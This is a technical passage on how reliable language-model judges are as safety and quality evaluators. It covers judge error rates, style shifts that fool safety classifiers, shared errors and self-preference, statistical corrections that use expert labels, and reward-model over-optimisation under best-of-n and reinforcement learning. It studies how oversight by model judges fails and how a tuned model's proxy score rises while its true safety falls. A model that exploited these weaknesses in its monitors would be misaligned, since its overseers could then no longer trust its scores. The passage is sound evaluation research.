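But the three untrained judges also did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. The average drop was about 3.5 points with or without training, so outdated training cannot explain most of the drop. One possible reason is that the stronger models' pairs probably concern harder problems, because the researchers kept a question only if the answering model got it right at least once and wrong at least once.

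Retraining provides better evidence that training data becomes outdated. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers did better at marking those answers in all nine comparisons, by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and lost at most 3.3 points on the weaker models' answers. A tester who uses a trained judge should therefore retrain it when a stronger model arrives, and should measure p and q again whether or not they retrain it.

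The test questions also need to be new to the judge. After training on the stronger models' answers, the Mistral-24B judge in the table scored 81.3% on new answers to questions it had seen in training, but 71.1% on questions it hadn't seen. Testing it only on questions it had seen would have overstated its accuracy by about ten points, which is more than its accuracy dropped in any of the comparisons with stronger answers.

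### Changes of style

A judge's error rates can change when only the style of the answers changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite 50 safe and 50 unsafe answers as bullet points, as news or as a story. People who marked the rewritten answers without seeing the original marks agreed with those marks at least 99% of the time, so the rewriting had left the answers about as harmful as before. Four safety judges marked the original and rewritten answers, and the story style affected their error rates the most.

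| Judge | q, original style | q, as a story | p, original style | p, as a story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| ShieldGemma | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| LLaMA Guard | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| WildGuard | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.94 |

With 50 unsafe answers, each one changes q by two points, so WildGuard's fall amounts to five answers and HarmBench's to twelve. The same HarmBench classifier did well on jailbroken replies in the study by Souly and colleagues, so a classifier's good results on one set of answers may not predict much about how it will do on the next.

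Such shifts can change the ranking of models. Suppose two models each give safe answers to 80% of prompts, but one writes plainly and the other writes in a storytelling style. With the HarmBench rates, the plain model would score 0.80 × 0.78 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 64.8% and the storytelling model 0.80 × 0.86 + 0.20 × 0.36 = 76.0%. The storytelling model would look 11 points safer, even though nobody tried to fool the judge.

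The tester's definition of safety can also differ from the judge's. For example, a hospital may want its model to discuss overdoses with doctors, while a school may not want its model to discuss them at all. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges would apply a new definition or take account of new context. The judges could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdicts when the context or definition departed from what they already treated as safe. The hospital should therefore measure p and q against its own definition, rather than assume that the judge follows the definition in its instructions.

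### Errors that the judge shares with the model

A judge's errors do more damage when the model makes the same ones. If both have learned the same false claim about a drug dose, the model will write it and the judge will mark it correct.

To measure how far two models' mistakes coincide, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had to allow for the fact that accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), uses multiple-choice questions and has the same form as kappa:

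CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

The observed agreement, c_obs, is the probability that the two models pick the same option if each draws its answer at random from its own stated probabilities, averaged over all questions. For one question it is the sum, over the options, of the first model's probability times the second's. The expected agreement is

c_exp = a₁ × a₂ + (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × average of 1/(n − 1)

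where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option and n is the number of options in a question. This is how often two models of that accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options.

If two models are always certain and each answers 80% of four-option questions correctly, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 × 1/3 = 0.653. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.71. A CAPA of 0 would mean that they agree no more than unrelated models would, and the maximum is 1.

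Goel and colleagues then had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without access to the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, and 67% of those by Llama-3.1-70B. But on the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B was right only 41% of the time, compared with 51% for Llama-3.1-70B.

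Across all the models, a judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the models' similarity to the judge. Accuracy explains much of this, because accurate models resemble a good judge and also deserve high scores. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65 and still statistically significant for every judge. These correlations do not prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less able, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

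Self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate its own answers, looks like the extreme case. Krumdick and colleagues found that judges passed more bad answers when judging their own, especially when they had no reference answer or had written the reference themselves. A human-written reference narrowed the gap. This suggests that much of the problem is that the judge shares the answering model's gaps in knowledge, rather than that it prefers a familiar style, though style may contribute. Either way, choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully solve the problem, because models from different companies can make the same mistakes.

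Models may be making similar mistakes more often. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so later ones may behave differently. If the trend has continued, q will tend to be lowest on the mistakes of the best models, where testers most need it to be high.

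### Why a panel of similar judges adds little

A common remedy for an unreliable judge is to take a majority vote of several judges. Voting helps less when the judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three judges each pass 20% of bad answers. If their errors are independent, at least two of them pass a given bad answer with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104, so voting nearly halves the error rate. If their errors are identical, the panel still passes 20% of bad answers, while requiring three times as many judgments.

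| Bad answers passed | One judge | Three judges, independent errors | Three judges, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0.80 for each judge | 20% | 10.4% | 20% |
| q = 0.40 for each judge | 60% | 64.8% | 60% |

With q = 0.40, each judge passes a bad answer 60% of the time, so a majority vote of three passes more bad answers than a single judge would, even when their errors are independent. Requiring all three to pass an answer would cut the share of bad answers passed to 0.6³ = 21.6%, but with p = 0.95 each, it would also reject about 14% of the good ones. If the judges make identical errors, both rules give the same results as a single judge.

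The same difference affects how strongly a unanimous verdict supports the conclusion that an answer is safe. If 90% of a model's answers are safe and a judge with p = 0.95 and q = 0.40 passes one, the probability that the answer is safe rises to 93.4%. Two more passes raise it to 97.3% if the judges are independent, but leave it at 93.4% if they are identical.

Real panels fall somewhere between fully independent and identical judges. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* cites evidence that panels of diverse smaller judges reduce some biases, but notes that averaging cannot remove an error that all the judges share, such as giving low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. A tester can place a given panel in this range by counting how many known bad answers all its judges pass. Out of 250 bad answers, three independent judges with q = 0.80 would all pass about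 two, and three identical ones would all pass 50.

Agreement between judges on unmarked answers cannot show how well a judge marks answers better than its own, because judges agree when they share a mistake as well as when they are right. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of memory in AI agents, reports that its judge, Qwen3-32B, agreed with GPT-5.4 on 92.8% of marks, and takes this as extra assurance that the choice of judge matters little. That may well be true, but agreement would be just as high if both judges made the same mistakes.

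### The case for model judges

However, model judges often agree with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *BLUEX v2*, the judge agreed with one human reviewer on 89.5% of marks and with another on 87.0%, while the two reviewers agreed with each other on 94.5%. In *QuArch* (2025), a test of reasoning about computer architecture, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the experts' consensus on 89.4% of answers, while the experts agreed with each other on 90.9%. The paper concludes that the judge is eminently suitable.

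The comparison in *QuArch* favors the judge, because the judge's figure measures agreement with the experts' consensus, while the experts' figure measures agreement with each other. When the first two experts disagreed, a third decided between them, so exactly one of the two matched the consensus. An average expert therefore matched it about 95.5% of the time and disagreed with it less than half as often as the judge did. That figure in turn favors the experts, because they helped form the consensus. Overall, the judge was good but probably not as good as an expert.

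Cost is a strong argument for model judges, and none of these experiments weakens it. Their consistency is more doubtful. A model judge doesn't get tired, but it can mark the same answer differently on different runs, and two good judges can disagree badly. In *FORCE-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on financial work, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same 25 business briefs. The correlations between their rankings for clarity, recency and relevance ranged from −0.03 to 0.29. GPT-5.2 gave every brief the same score for citations, which is consistent but doesn't distinguish better briefs from worse ones.

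High agreement with human markers is the strongest evidence for trusting a judge when the judge has a correct reference or can answer the question itself. In an encouraging result from *AMA-Bench*, Qwen3-32B marked answers by GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, and matched the human marks on 92.7% of 300 items. The human annotators worked from reference answers, a practice that the results of Krumdick and colleagues support. High agreement is much weaker evidence for long research reports, for questions beyond the judge's ability, and for cases where nobody has tested the judge on the style of the answers or the definition of safety being used.

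Crowdworkers may do worse than a model judge even where the judge does badly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues asked both models and crowdworkers to pick out the few bad texts among many good ones, which is close to measuring q. The task was difficult for both, but the models did better overall. A tester who doubts a model judge is therefore better off paying experts to mark a sample of answers before replacing the judge with crowdworkers.

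## Correcting the judge's scores with expert labels

A tester can use expert labels on a sample of answers to estimate how often the judge errs, then correct the judge's score on the whole test. This works, but it saves fewer expert labels than one might hope, especially when the judge is weaker than the model.

### What agreement leaves open

Judge bias equals the share of all answers that the judge wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly rejects:

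judge bias = (1 − q)(1 − b) − (1 − p)b

Agreement is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts give the same mark:

agreement = bp + (1 − b)q

The hypothetical judge wrongly passes 6% of all the answers and wrongly rejects 4.5%. Its bias is only +0.015 because the two kinds of error mostly cancel, but it is wrong on 10.5% of the answers in total, so its agreement with the expert labels is 1 − 0.105 = 0.895.

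Agreement measures how many errors a judge makes, but not whether those errors raise or lower the score. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with agreement r can have a bias of 1 − r in either direction, provided the model gives enough bad answers (or enough good ones) for all the errors to be of one kind. For example, if a model gives 900 safe answers and 100 unsafe ones, its true score is 90%. A judge that passes every answer agrees with the experts on 90% of them but gives the model 100%. Agreement is also 90% for a judge that catches all 100 unsafe answers but rejects 100 safe ones, and that judge gives the model 80%.

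The same judge can score one model too high and another too low. A judge with agreement r on each model is guaranteed to rank two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 20 points at 90% agreement. To guarantee the right order for models two points apart, the judge would need agreement above 99% on each.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated running ordinary significance tests on a biased judge's marks. In one simulation with pass/fail marks, the judge had a kappa of 0.81, which many researchers would call almost perfect agreement. The tests still found a nonexistent difference about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

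A judge with low agreement can also rank models correctly. Dorner and colleagues tested this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with a simulated judge that had the right answer only 60% of the time and otherwise picked a wrong one at random. It still ranked the models almost correctly, because random errors affect all models alike. Errors distort a ranking when they depend on which model the judge is marking.

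### How a weak judge can reverse a ranking

Suppose a judge marks a test by answering each question itself and counting a model's answer as correct when it matches the judge's. The test has ten yes/no questions, and the judge gets the first seven right and the last three wrong. Each model is strictly better than the judge, meaning it gets the first seven right and at least one of the last three.

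| | Questions 1–7 | Question 8 | Question 9 | Question 10 | True score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's own answers | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | 70% | 100% |
| Model A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 80% | 90% |
| Model B | right | right | right | wrong | 90% | 80% |
| Model C | right | right | right | right | 100% | 70% |

The judge ranks the models in exactly the reverse of their true order. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so when the judge gets a question wrong, it gives the mark to models that make the same mistake and withholds it from models that answer correctly. Each question that a model gets right and the judge gets wrong therefore adds ten points to the model's true score and takes ten points off its proxy score.

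Dorner and colleagues prove that this happens with any set of strictly better binary classifiers. Real models are seldom strictly better than a judge, though the paper cites evidence that better classifiers mostly come close. With four options, the judge and the model can also choose different wrong answers, and the judge then correctly marks the model wrong. The effect is milder in practice but still large. When Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU correctly, graded the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024, it ranked them badly out of order, though not in full reverse.

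### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. A language-model judge is also an imperfect test, so the same formula applies. The proxy score rises in a straight line with the true score:

proxy score = (1 − q) + b(p + q − 1)

The tester measures p and q on answers that experts have labelled, runs the judge on the whole test to get the proxy score, and solves for b:

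estimated true score = (proxy score + q − 1) / (p + q − 1)

For the invented model, this gives (0.915 + 0.40 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.40 − 1) = 0.315 / 0.35 = 0.90, which is the true value.

The estimate is correct because p and q are exactly right. The denominator is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers at the same rate. With a poor judge, the formula therefore divides by a small number, which magnifies any error. If the tester measures p as 0.96 instead of 0.95, the estimate falls from 90% to 87.5%. An error in q matters less here because only a tenth of the answers are bad, so measuring q as 0.50 instead of 0.40 raises the estimate only to 92.2%.

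Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the estimate, where N is the number of answers that only the judge marks, and m_good and m_bad are the numbers of good and bad answers that the experts label:

variance = [proxy × (1 − proxy)/N + (1 − b)² × q(1 − q)/m_bad + b² × p(1 − p)/m_good] / (p + q − 1)²

Suppose experts label 200 random answers, 180 safe and 20 unsafe, and the judge marks an unlimited number. The corrected score then has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 5.2 points. If the tester ignored the judge and reported the share of the 200 answers that the experts labeled safe, the standard error would be only 2.12 points. Lee and colleagues suggest reducing the error by choosing how many answers of each kind to label, but in this example even the best split (about 160 safe and 40 unsafe)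 would only reduce it to 5.0 points.

The formula beats expert labels alone only if the judge is good enough. Lee and colleagues derive the threshold. If p and q are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for a model with a true score of 50%, and about 0.93 for a model with a true score of 90%. They tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two answers is better, and none met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

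Measuring p and q once and reusing them for every model can give badly wrong results, even though p and q seem to describe only the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw marks of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with shared values of p and q increased the error. It put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded the true difference.

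The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its p + q − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Measuring p and q separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's bias directly instead of measuring p and q. Experts label a random sample of the model's answers, and the judge marks the sample and a much larger set of other answers. The tester works out how far the judge's pass rate on the sample is from the experts' and corrects the judge's pass rate on the other answers by that amount:

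estimate = judge's pass rate on the other answers + (experts' pass rate − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose experts label 200 of the invented model's answers and pass 179 of them, or 89.5%. The judge also passes 179 of the 200, made up of 167 safe answers and 12 unsafe ones. It passes 91.5% of the answers the experts did not label. The judge's bias in the sample is zero, so the corrected estimate is 91.5%, although the true score is 90%.

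This estimator is right on average but noisy. With unlimited judge marks, its variance is the share of answers on which the judge and the experts disagree, minus the square of the judge bias, all divided by the number of expert labels. In the example, the standard error is √((0.105 − 0.0002) / 200), or 2.29 points. The experts' labels alone would give a more precise estimate.

To prevent this, the tester can give the judge's marks a weight, w:

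estimate = experts' pass rate + w × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the sample)

The bracket compares how the judge marked the sample with how it marked everything else. In the example, it passed the sample less often, by two points, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more bad answers than usual. The weight sets how far to adjust for that. A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the untuned version. The weight that minimises the variance is

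w = covariance of true and proxy marks / ((1 + n/N) × variance of proxy marks)

where n is the number of expert labels and N the number of other answers. For unlimited judge marks this is 0.0315 / 0.0778 = 0.405, so the estimate is 89.5 + 0.405 × 2 = 90.3%. In practice the tester has to estimate the weight from the labelled sample as well.

The Rogan–Gladen correction is the same formula with a weight of 1 / (p + q − 1), which is almost 3 here. It therefore adjusts several times too much, and the excess is largest when the judge is poor. The table compares all four estimates, assuming unlimited judge marks. Its last column shows how many expert labels would give the same precision without the judge.

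| Method | Estimate from this sample | Standard error | Equivalent expert labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 89.5% | 2.12 points | 200 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 90.3% | 1.97 points | 233 |
| Untuned prediction-powered inference | 91.5% | 2.29 points | 172 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 95.0% | 5.2 points | 33 |

Simulations also favour prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that its estimator did better than the untuned version across many settings, and that both had less bias and more efficient confidence intervals than Rogan–Gladen. In Fiedler's biology comparison, the tuned version was the only method that correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8.

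One advantage of Rogan–Gladen is that the labelled answers need not contain the usual share of bad ones. A tester who wants to measure q well may collect as many unsafe answers as safe ones. In such a set, the invented judge has a bias of 0.60 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5, or 27.5 points. Untuned prediction-powered inference would subtract that from 91.5% and give 64%. Rogan–Gladen would still be right on average, as long as p and q were the same in both sets.

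To use prediction-powered inference, the tester must therefore draw the labelled answers at random from the test. Arawjo adds that nobody should adjust the judge's instructions after looking at those labels, because the judge would then do better on the labelled answers than on the rest, and the correction would be too small. He recommends at least 30 labels for each model, and his software does not apply the correction with fewer than 15. The labelled answers must also come from the current version of the model.

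### Why the judge can replace half the labels at most

The tuned version makes 200 labels worth 233, and no other method of the same general kind would do better. Dorner and colleagues prove that the judge's marks can multiply the value of the expert labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the true marks and the proxy marks, counting each pass as 1 and each fail as 0. The square, ρ², is the share of the variation in the experts' marks that the judge's marks account for. Unlimited judge marks can remove the uncertainty that comes from this share. Only more expert labels can reduce the rest.

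The proof covers every unbiased estimator that uses a random sample of labels and pass/fail marks from the judge. It assumes that the tester does not know p and q in advance and does not model how the marks depend on the prompt. In the example, ρ² is about 0.14, so the multiplier is 1 / 0.86, or about 1.17, and a little lower if judge marks are limited. If the test has only 1,000 answers and experts label 200 of them, those labels are equivalent to about 226 labels, according to a formula that Arawjo gives.

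Dorner and colleagues then ask how large ρ² can be when the judge is weaker than the model. They count the judge as weaker if its agreement is no higher than the model's true score. For yes/no questions that the judge marks by comparing the model's answers with its own, this means the judge is no more accurate than the model. They prove that if agreement is also at least 0.5, ρ² is at most 0.5.

The reason is that when agreement is no higher than the true score, at least half of the judge's rejections are wrong. In that case, the judge makes at least as many errors as the model gives bad answers. Its errors are the bad answers it accepts and the good ones it rejects. The bad answers it accepts count towards both totals, so it must reject at least as many good answers as bad ones. The invented judge narrowly fits this description, with 40 correct rejections and 45 wrong ones.

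For pass/fail marks, the squared correlation can be written as a product:

ρ² = (p + q − 1) × (share of passed answers that are good + share of rejected answers that are bad − 1)

In the example, ρ² is 0.35 × (0.934 + 0.471 − 1) = 0.14. If at most half of the rejected answers are bad, the second factor is at most 0.5. The first factor is at most 1, so ρ² is at most 0.5 when both factors are positive. Requiring agreement of at least 0.5 rules out a judge that is usually wrong, whose marks the tester could reverse.

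When ρ² is 0.5, the multiplier is 2, so 100 is the fewest labels that can match the precision of 200. Even a multiplier of 2 is hard to reach. A judge that caught all 100 of the invented model's unsafe answers but also rejected 100 safe ones would have a multiplier of 1.8. If a judge grades a strictly better yes/no classifier by comparing the classifier's answers with its own, as in the ten-question test, the multiplier is at most 1.125.

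High agreement also does not ensure any saving. A judge that rejects one answer in ten at random has no bias on the invented model and an agreement of 82%, but its marks are unrelated to whether the answers are correct, so ρ² is zero.

Even a very accurate judge can fall under the limit. If a model gives safe answers to 99% of prompts, a judge that agrees with experts on 98% of the model's answers counts as weaker than the model. The safer the model, the more accurate the judge must be to save more than half the labels.

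Arawjo's rule of thumb is to aim for a ρ² of at least 0.4 and to do without the judge if ρ² is below 0.2. By that rule, the tester in the example should drop the judge and pay for 33 more labels. But the rule doesn't account for the cost of a label. If each label takes an oncologist several hours, saving 33 of them may be well worth running a judge.

### What the experiments found

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible multiplier for real judges. On MMLU, they replaced the answer key with the judge's own answers. The multiplier stayed below 2, and often far below, except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. It stayed below 2 even when GPT-4 judged Llama 3 70B, a case the theorem does not cover because GPT-4 is the stronger model.

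On MT-Bench, GPT-4 chose the better of two answers, and the researchers compared its choices with the experts' majority vote. The multiplier came close to 2 for some of the six models but never reached it. On TruthfulQA, it stayed below 2 even when the strongest model tested judged the weakest.

A judge that states how confident it is gives more information than one that only passes or fails an answer. The researchers therefore used the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each model's answer on MMLU. This raised the multiplier for every model they tried, but only to slightly above 2 for Llama 3 70B and still below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. They also extended the factor-of-two limit to judges that state their confidence, but only for prediction-powered inference. Such a judge counts as weaker than the model if its agreement, calculated from recalibrated probabilities, is no higher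 than the model's true score.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer judges may do better on the same tests, but the models people most want to evaluate have also improved, and the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates.

### Ways round the limit

The limit does not apply when answers are so much easier to check than to produce that the judge makes fewer errors than the model. Dorner and colleagues show that if the judge's error rate is ε times the model's rate of bad answers, the multiplier for prediction-powered inference is at most 2/ε. Suppose the invented model writes code and the judge can run it, which raises p to 0.99 and q to 0.95. Then ρ² is 0.85, and 200 expert labels combined with the judge's scores give about as much precision as 1,360 expert labels alone. This is the most promising way around the limit, but it works only for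 tasks where answers are this easy to check. It helps little with long research reports, where the best judges miss about half of the planted errors.

A specialised judge can help where there is plenty of training data, but that data must cost less than the labels the judge is meant to save, and the tester needs a separate set of labels to correct the trained judge. The experiments by Singh and colleagues suggest that such a judge may also do worse on newer models' answers. Testers can instead train a classifier to predict where an ordinary judge can be trusted. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched human preferences on 68% of comparisons, and a classifier picked out the comparisons on which GPT-5.2 and humans were likely to agree. The classifier faces the same difficulty as the judge, because it has to recognise mistakes that the judge misses.

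Stratified sampling divides the test into groups, such as school subjects, and corrects the judge's scores within each. A judge that is weaker than the model overall may be stronger in some groups and save more than half the labels there. Dorner and colleagues looked for such groups among the 57 subjects of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the multiplier was below 2 in every subject. When those two models judged GPT-4, it exceeded 2 in only six subjects for one judge and one subject for the other. Most subjects had a higher multiplier than the test as a whole, so stratifying is worth doing, but it is unlikely to raise a weak judge's multiplier above 2. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes some newer methods that use earlier marks to choose which answers to label next. These methods also fall outside the theorem, which assumes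 that the tester samples at random.

Finally, a tester can limit how bad the judge is assumed to be. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) does this with constrained maximum likelihood. It keeps p and q within set bounds and searches for the values of b, p and q that make all the observed marks most probable, including those on answers that only the judge has marked.

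If the tester knew p and q exactly, the expert labels would be worth 1 + (N/n)ρ² times their number, which grows without limit as the judge marks more answers. With 10,000 judge marks, the 200 labels in the example would be worth about 1,600. The gain is limited when the tester has to learn p and q from the labels. If the tester instead fixes p and q at wrong values, the estimate is biased, and further judge marks do not remove the bias. With few labels, the reduction in noise can outweigh this bias, but with many labels the unconstrained methods do better.

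Nobody knows p and q exactly for a new model, so Shen and colleagues estimate bounds from the labelled sample. For each rate, they use the range that contains it with 75% probability, given the labels. These bounds therefore add no outside knowledge about the judge, and the gains are much smaller. On a set of toxic comments, the method's mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) was up to about 9% lower than that of the other unstratified methods, roughly what 10% more expert labels would achieve. A version that also grouped answers by the judge's confidence cut the error by more than 30% on a set of safety answers when labels were scarce, which is like having over 40% more labels.

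These gains are useful, but the judges in the main experiments were larger than the models they judged. Llama 3.1 8B judged a model with half a billion parameters, and Llama 3.3 70B judged one with 7 billion. Shen and colleagues also note that their theory covers fixed values of p and q, not bounds that come from the same labels as the estimate. A tester with a weak judge and a strong model could try the method, but should still plan to collect about as many expert labels as before.

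## Testing whether the score survives optimisation

A tester can use expert labels to correct a judge's score only while the judge makes errors at the rates the tester measured. Developers continue to change a model after its first evaluation, and if they keep the changes that raise the judge's score, those error rates shift.

### What tuning does to a corrected score

Suppose a developer tunes the invented model against the invented judge for longer than in the earlier example, so that the true score, b, falls from 0.90 to 0.85 instead of 0.88. As before, q falls from 0.40 to 0.10 and p stays at 0.95. The proxy score nevertheless rises from 0.915 to

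0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.90 = 0.9425

In a test of 1,000 answers, 150 are now unsafe instead of 100, and the judge passes 135 of them instead of 60.

Putting the new score into the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates gives (0.9425 + 0.40 − 1) / 0.35, or 97.9%. That is almost 13 points too high, whereas the uncorrected score is about 9 points too high. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels is more accurate, but it would subtract only the old bias of 1.5 points and give about 92.8%, which is still too high.

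With the new value of q, the formula gives 0.0425 / 0.05, which is the correct 85%. But the denominator has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.05, so measuring p as 0.96 instead of 0.95 would now give 71%. If experts label 200 new answers, the corrected score has a standard error of about 33 points, compared with 2.5 points for the experts' labels alone. The judge's marks now barely correlate with the true marks (ρ² is about 0.006), so even the best method of combining them with the 200 expert labels would be only as precise as using 201 expert labels alone. The tester therefore has to measure the error rates again after each round of training, and may find that the judge is no longer worth using.

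### Optimising in measured steps

A tester can also find out beforehand how much tuning it takes to make a score misleading. The tester selects or trains for a high proxy score, increasing this optimisation pressure in steps. At each step, the tester records the judge's score and has a better evaluator mark a random sample of the same answers. This evaluator might be a panel of experts with plenty of time or, if the judge saw only the code, a full set of program tests. Its marks and the test prompts must be kept out of the training.

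Over-optimisation begins when the judge's score keeps rising but the better evaluator's score starts to fall. Finding that point takes many labels. For an 80% chance of detecting a drop in b from 0.90 to 0.85, a tester needs about 680 labels at each of the two steps being compared, though using the same prompts at both would probably reduce this number.

The simplest way to apply pressure is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n answers to each prompt, the judge scores them all, and the tester keeps the one with the highest score. This requires no training and no access to the model's inner workings, so an outside tester can do it. Raising n from 1 to 4, 16 and 64 increases the pressure in steps.

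Researchers measure how far selection or training has moved a model from the original by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become. For best-of-n it is

distance = log n − (n − 1)/n

The logarithm is natural, so the unit is the nat. The derivation ranks all the answers the model might give to a prompt by the judge's score, with u as an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Keeping the best of n makes an answer at position u about n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely, so the top answers become n times as likely and the bottom ones are almost never selected. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives the formula.

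At n = 16 the distance is 2.77 − 0.94 = 1.84 nats. The distance grows slowly with n, and doubling it takes an n of about 107. The formula assumes that the judge never gives two answers the same score. A judge that only passes or fails answers produces many ties, so the real distance is smaller.

Selection does not always lead to over-optimisation. Suppose the original model gives n answers to each prompt, the invented judge picks any one that it passes, and every prompt is equally likely to get a safe answer. With n = 2, the proxy score is 99.3% and the true score is about 93%. As n grows, the proxy score approaches 100% and the true score levels off at 93.4%, the share of passed answers that are safe. The proxy score becomes misleading, but the true score never falls, because p and q stay the same. It can fall only if stronger optimisation leads to answers that the judge marks less accurately.

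### The shape of the curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the two curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A reward model learns to score answers from people's comparisons of them. Collecting human labels at every step would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one.

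They used both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes highly scored answers more likely. With d as the square root of the KL distance, these formulas fitted the true score, measured from a starting value of 0:

best-of-n: true score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (α − β × log d)

α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that d, or four times the KL distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more slowly, returning to its starting value at about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start.

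The table shows the best-of-n curve for invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| n | Distance (nats) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A tester who stopped at n = 16 would have seen only improvement. The researchers chose their best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it at n = 60,000. This is good evidence for the formula, at least in their set-up.

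Larger reward models and more training data gave higher true scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its true score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting point, and the gap between proxy and true scores was almost the same. The researchers tried only these two sizes, so this is weak evidence that stronger models don't over-optimise against a fixed judge more than weaker ones do.

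Distances are not comparable between methods, because reinforcement learning moved the model much further than best-of-n for the same change in score. If a score survives best-of-n at 4 nats, that therefore doesn't show whether it will survive reinforcement learning up to 4 nats. Comparing true scores at the same proxy score works better, because the two methods then looked fairly similar, although reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and true scores and reached a higher peak true score.

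*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. The paper used GPT-4's preferences to measure true quality, so its curve for true quality could be wrong.

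### Penalties for moving away from the original

Developers often keep a model close to the original by subtracting a penalty from the reward in proportion to the KL distance between them. In the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, this had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. At the same distance, a penalised model had the same true score as an unpenalised one but a higher proxy score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers caution that other training settings might give a different result.

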